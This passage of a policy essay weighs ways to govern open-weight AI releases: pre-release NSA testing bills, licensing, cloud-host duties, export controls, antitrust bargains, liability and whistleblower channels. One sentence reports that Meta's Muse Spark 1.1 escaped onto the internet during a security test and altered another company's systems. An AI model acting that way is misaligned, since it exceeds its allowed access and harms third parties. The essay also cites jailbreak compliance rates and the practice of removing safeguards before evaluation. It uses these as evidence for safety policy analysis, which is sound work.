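| Treaty amendment | 15 months to adopt; still not in force | Nobody directly, though some countries copied its rules | The company never made a second release |

Speed depended largely on how many organisations or governments had to agree. Two organisations could set up CERT, and nobody had much reason to resist it because it had no power over anyone. The amendment needs acceptance from 37 governments. Open models now take four to seven months to match the hacking ability of closed ones, so a government that takes fifteen months to write a rule after noticing a danger in a closed model will probably be too late for the first open model that poses the same danger.

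### Few repeats prove little

CERT was followed by more repeats than any other response in the table, but this is a poor measure of it because its founders wanted it to limit damage and writing a harmful program costs almost nothing. Gene editing and iron fertilisation had the fewest repeats. Anyone who wanted to try again in those fields needed money and, usually, customers. Companies in both fields have closed or become inactive, possibly for lack of money rather than because of the rules.

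The absence of repeats may also be due to luck. If there were a 5% chance each year that somebody would repeat an act without any response, fourteen years would pass without a repeat about 49% of the time. A response that made repeats impossible would raise that to 100%, so fourteen years without a repeat are only about twice as likely after a perfect response as after a useless one. None of the cases has a control group, and every response came with publicity, which may explain part of any effect.

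### Who stopped and who carried on

Comparisons between actors in the same field are more informative, and they suggest that controls restrain only people who depend on an institution. Harvard's scientists, who depended on a university, outside reviewers and a host country, never released their chalk dust, while Make Sunsets depended on none of these and kept launching balloons. Flu researchers with public grants paused their work, but a funding rule could not have stopped the company that paid for the horsepox synthesis.

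Something similar happened in AI in June 2026, when an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that Chinese laboratories kept releasing their own models. Zhipu AI published GLM-5.2 that month, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, but Anthropic could still offer Mythos 5 only to approved American institutions.

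He Jiankui doesn't fit the pattern neatly, because he depended on a university and on doctors but got past them with a forged certificate. The American rider on embryo editing restricts private companies too, so the pattern isn't a simple division between public and private money. Whether controls work seems to depend on whether people need something that an institution can withhold, and whether they can get it by deception. The controls may also look more effective than they were, because people who ask permission tend to be cautious already, and some of them might have stopped anyway.

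Controls that mainly stop careful actors may do less good than the number of people they stop suggests. Suppose twenty developers could each publish a dangerous model. Fifteen are careful and each have a 5% chance of wrongly publishing one, while five are careless and each have a 20% chance. If they act independently, the chance that at least one publishes is about 85%. Stopping all fifteen careful developers lowers it to 67%, while stopping only the five careless ones lowers it to 54%.

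### Public money and public computers

The bird flu rules could be enforced through grants because the scientists needed the funding, but Moonshot doesn't need an American grant. A government can still attach conditions to anything a developer does want from it, such as computing time.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. It found that the models are widely used across the American economy, though much of that use is hard to track. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the committees want a national open-weight initiative with public computing power and shared facilities for testing models. The government could then require any model trained on those computers to pass the tests before it is published. This would suit universities and start-ups,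 but a company rich enough to train the most dangerous models could avoid the requirement by using its own data centres.

Most of the committees' other conditions apply to buyers. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, these conditions would ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and stop organisations from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants. Such pressure can influence businesses. Cursor, which built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, told the committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open models.

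The committees compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress's intelligence specialists warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and removing it later cost billions. The comparison is reasonable for a government worried about depending on Chinese suppliers. It is less useful for preventing attacks, because an attacker doesn't need a federal contract to use a model, and government funding couldn't get the model removed from the attacker's computer.

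### Testing before anyone can download

Mandatory testing would reach developers who want nothing from the government. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which two members of the House introduced on 10 November. The bill would require developers of covered models to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access before release, along with information about training and safety tests. The agency would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension. Developers could generally release a model only after following the agency's recommendations, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

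Senators have been working on a similar bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. OpenAI has also asked for compulsory rules, including independent assessment and tests that a model must pass before release, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). The current Congress has little time left to pass the House bill, but one of the bill's sponsors, Josh Gottheimer, belongs to the party that is about to control both chambers.

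In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) objects to the current exemption for open models. During a security test, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in excusing it from the same tests because its weights will be public. There is a good case for testing version 1.2 more thoroughly, since Meta won't be able to correct or withdraw copies that others have downloaded, as it could with 1.1.

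Such testing can be useful even though users can strip out an open model's safeguards, because testers can remove the safeguards themselves before they measure what the model can do. OpenAI did roughly this when it trained gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks. Removing the safeguards first is a better answer to critics who call the testing pointless than MacCarthy's, which is that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, by retraining.

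Somebody also has to decide which results permit a release. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* proposes a tiered system in which developers may publish more capable models only as they produce credible evidence that they can manage the risks. Developers could present this evidence in a safety case, which makes a precise claim about a model and explains how the evidence supports it.

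That evidence is hard to collect for rare dangers. If 300 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model all fail, a tester can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of such attempts succeed. Strangers could make far more than 300 attempts, using methods nobody thought of during the tests. If they succeed, a developer can move a hosted model back to a stricter tier, but it can't do the same with published weights.

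Tiers and reviews also do little about developers who ignore them. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. The Centre for Future Generations observes that, at about the same time, DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored better on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks measure different things from Anthropic's danger tests, so R1 may not have been as risky. It is also hard to imagine a Chinese company handing an unreleased model to the NSA.

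### A licence to publish

A government that can refuse a release is in effect licensing publication, which American courts have long distrusted. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing regime should protect free speech either way.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor who wanted to ban a film had to act quickly, take the matter to court and bear the burden of proof there. The House bill's 60-day limit would fit that approach, as would its rule that a developer may go ahead if the government misses that deadline. But under that rule, an agency with too few staff would approve dangerous models by default.

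Requiring the government to prove its case would protect developers from officials who dislike a model's politics or its maker. It would also bring back a problem from the H5N1 dispute, because proving that a model can help make a weapon may mean explaining how. A court could hear the evidence in private, but the public would then trust the result somewhat less. Even a perfectly fair licence could not stop publication in China or control copies that somebody had already leaked.

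### Hosts and cloud firms

MacCarthy would deal with foreign releases by regulating the places where people get and run the models. Most users download weights from a site such as Hugging Face or rent computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. If a model failed its safety tests, these companies would have to stop offering it. He accepts that some people would still find copies, but argues that governments are right to ban guns and child abuse images even though those bans don't stop everyone either.

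Duties on cloud firms would probably restrict the largest models most, for as long as running them remains expensive. Most people who want to run Kimi K3 will have to rent the many chips it needs from a company that could check what its customers run, while users of gpt-oss can run it without a cloud firm. But checking every customer's work would intrude on many businesses that have done nothing wrong, and a user can rename or alter a model file to make it harder to recognise.

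Removing a model from the main sites would keep casual users away from it but wouldn't stop people from sharing copies privately, as they did with LLaMA in 2023. MacCarthy thinks the real gap is facilities and companies outside American jurisdiction. He would require any company that sells a model in the United States to follow American safety rules, and he would seek China's cooperation on narrow, shared dangers. That requirement would provide less leverage over a company that gives its weights away, but Moonshot also sells a hosted service and may want American customers for it.

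### Export controls from both ends

Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a developer has published weights, but only at chokepoints, where many users or developers need something from a few suppliers. Advanced chips are the obvious example because, unlike weights, they can't be freely copied.

Even there, a rule works only if it is enforced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. The Commerce Department investigated the company for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, but did not put it on a restricted list until 23 November 2026.

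Controlling the weights themselves would be harder. Just Security, a law and policy journal, published the objection that developers would have to check every user's identity, "destroying the core of open access", and that export rules would do little about misuse inside the United States. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup Not an Overhaul* warns that broad controls could push work into countries with looser rules and make models harder to track. A second essay in Just Security predicts that shutting down American open-weight development would shift the world towards Chinese models without slowing China down. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends dropping controls that miss their aims and keeping a mix of open and closed models, so that defensive tools can spread.

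The Chinese government could restrict developers that the US government can't. On 16 October 2026 it proposed requiring licences to export the weights of some powerful models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would need a licence if it took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. No Chinese model released by 20 October appeared to have reached the training threshold, and only four, including Kimi K3, had reached the parameter threshold.

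China's Commerce Ministry said it wanted to prevent malicious groups from using the technology to attack critical infrastructure, among other targets. American officials have similar worries. But The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that open-source exports could get automatic licences, in which case the proposed rule might stop very few releases. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a signal that Beijing could cut off the supply later, and it does seem better suited to sending that signal than to reviewing each model for danger.

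China's draft rule does not cover technology that is already public. ChinaTalk notes that this gives companies a reason to rush out large models before the rule becomes final. They could also design models with slightly fewer than two trillion parameters. Shivam writes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that foreigners could keep using certain hosted AI services without a licence. The American order of June did the reverse, restricting two hosted models while published weights stayed outside the export rules. China's approach makes more sense for preventing misuse, since a company can still cut off a hosted service.

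### An antitrust bargain

Developers may accept conditions more readily if they get something in return. American AI companies want to work together against security threats, including distillation by Chinese rivals, but antitrust law limits agreements between competitors, so they have asked Congress for a safe harbour, a legal protection for this kind of cooperation. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it to companies that commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

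The main aim is to give businesses an alternative to Chinese models, which accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. There could be a safety benefit too. In a government evaluation in 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used common tricks, while the American models tested for comparison complied with 8%. Honest businesses would be safer with models that resist such tricks, but the difference matters much less to attackers, who can edit the weights.

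The bargain would also increase the number of powerful open models. A release schedule would put pressure on the evaluators, especially if they got a doubtful result in May for a model that a company had promised by June and its customers had planned around. Congress would have to make clear that a failed evaluation excuses the company from its promise. The Manhattan Institute admits that the range of suitable models is narrow, because they must be good enough to beat Chinese ones and safe enough to publish without giving away too much of a company's technology. Chinese developers would gain nothing from an exemption from American antitrust law, so the offer wouldn't change what they publish.

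### Paying for the damage

Lau and colleagues report that a group of American business leaders, the Leadership Now Project, has called for AI liability rules, compulsory incident reporting and a power to halt catastrophically risky models. Liability has the advantage that the government doesn't have to judge each model beforehand. A developer that expects to pay for damage should also test more carefully.

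Liability works poorly for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer with $5 billion publishes a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer's expected payment is at most $5 million. Compulsory insurance would help a little, though insurers' funds are limited too.

Proving the case would also be difficult. A stranger might have downloaded the weights, retrained them and passed them to the person who did the harm, and the developer would blame those two people. A duty of care partly addresses this because a court would ask whether the developer took reasonable precautions before release. It would be hard to collect damages from a foreign company with no American assets. Once a model is out, its publisher can't take it back, even under threat of a lawsuit, but the threat might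 persuade other companies to stop hosting it.

### Colleagues who could raise the alarm

Craig Mello knew of a pregnancy from He Jiankui's experiment about seven months before the public did, but objected only in private. People inside an AI company can be in a similar position before a release, knowing more about the test results than any regulator.

Only one person needs to raise an alarm, so the arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse favors reporting. If five colleagues know of a danger and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 67%. False alarms also become more likely. If each has a 2% chance of wrongly reporting a harmless project, there is nearly a 10% chance that someone will. But a confidential office can check a mistaken report in a few days, whereas failure to report a dangerous model can't be corrected after release. The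 calculation fails if everyone assumes that somebody else has already reported the danger, which may have happened with He Jiankui.

The World Health Organization committee's confidential channel for reporting unsafe gene editing would be a sensible model. An AI version would need a named office that protects the jobs of people who report and can ask for a short delay while it investigates. The office would have to act quickly because several developers have announced a model and published its weights on the same day. Employees of a Chinese company would need a channel in China, since reporting to an American agency could put them in serious danger. Defenders can still use a warning received after publication to decide what to prepare for.

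### Preparing for models already in circulation

Unlike licences and export rules, response teams can help people harmed by a foreign model or by one downloaded years ago, and they don't need the developer's cooperation to do it.

Governments can also test open models without waiting for an attack. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has evaluated Chinese open models after their release. The National Law Review reports that the center called GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at that time, and judged it comparable to an American model about six months older. Open weights make such testing easy, because officials can download a model, remove its safeguards and see what it can do. A team that did this as soon as each major model appeared could warn hospitals and software companies about the attacks to expect.

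Reporting duties could give the same team information. NOAA's experience with weather modification suggests that requiring reports achieves little if nobody looks for missing ones. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand reporting of safety incidents. For open models, the duty to report would have to cover cloud firms and the victims of attacks as well as developers.

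Funding for this work is modest so far. MeriTalk reports that Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in 2027, roughly 3% more than in 2026. The agency helps protect hospitals, water systems and power grids, and only a small part of the money would go specifically to AI. The House has also formed an AI caucus, which can't repair computer systems but plans to examine serious incidents quickly and advise Congress.

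Building the capacity to respond to attacks works much better against hacking than against biological weapons. Preparing for an engineered virus means paying for disease surveillance and laboratories before anyone knows which virus to expect, so for biological weapons the strongest case is still for testing models before release.
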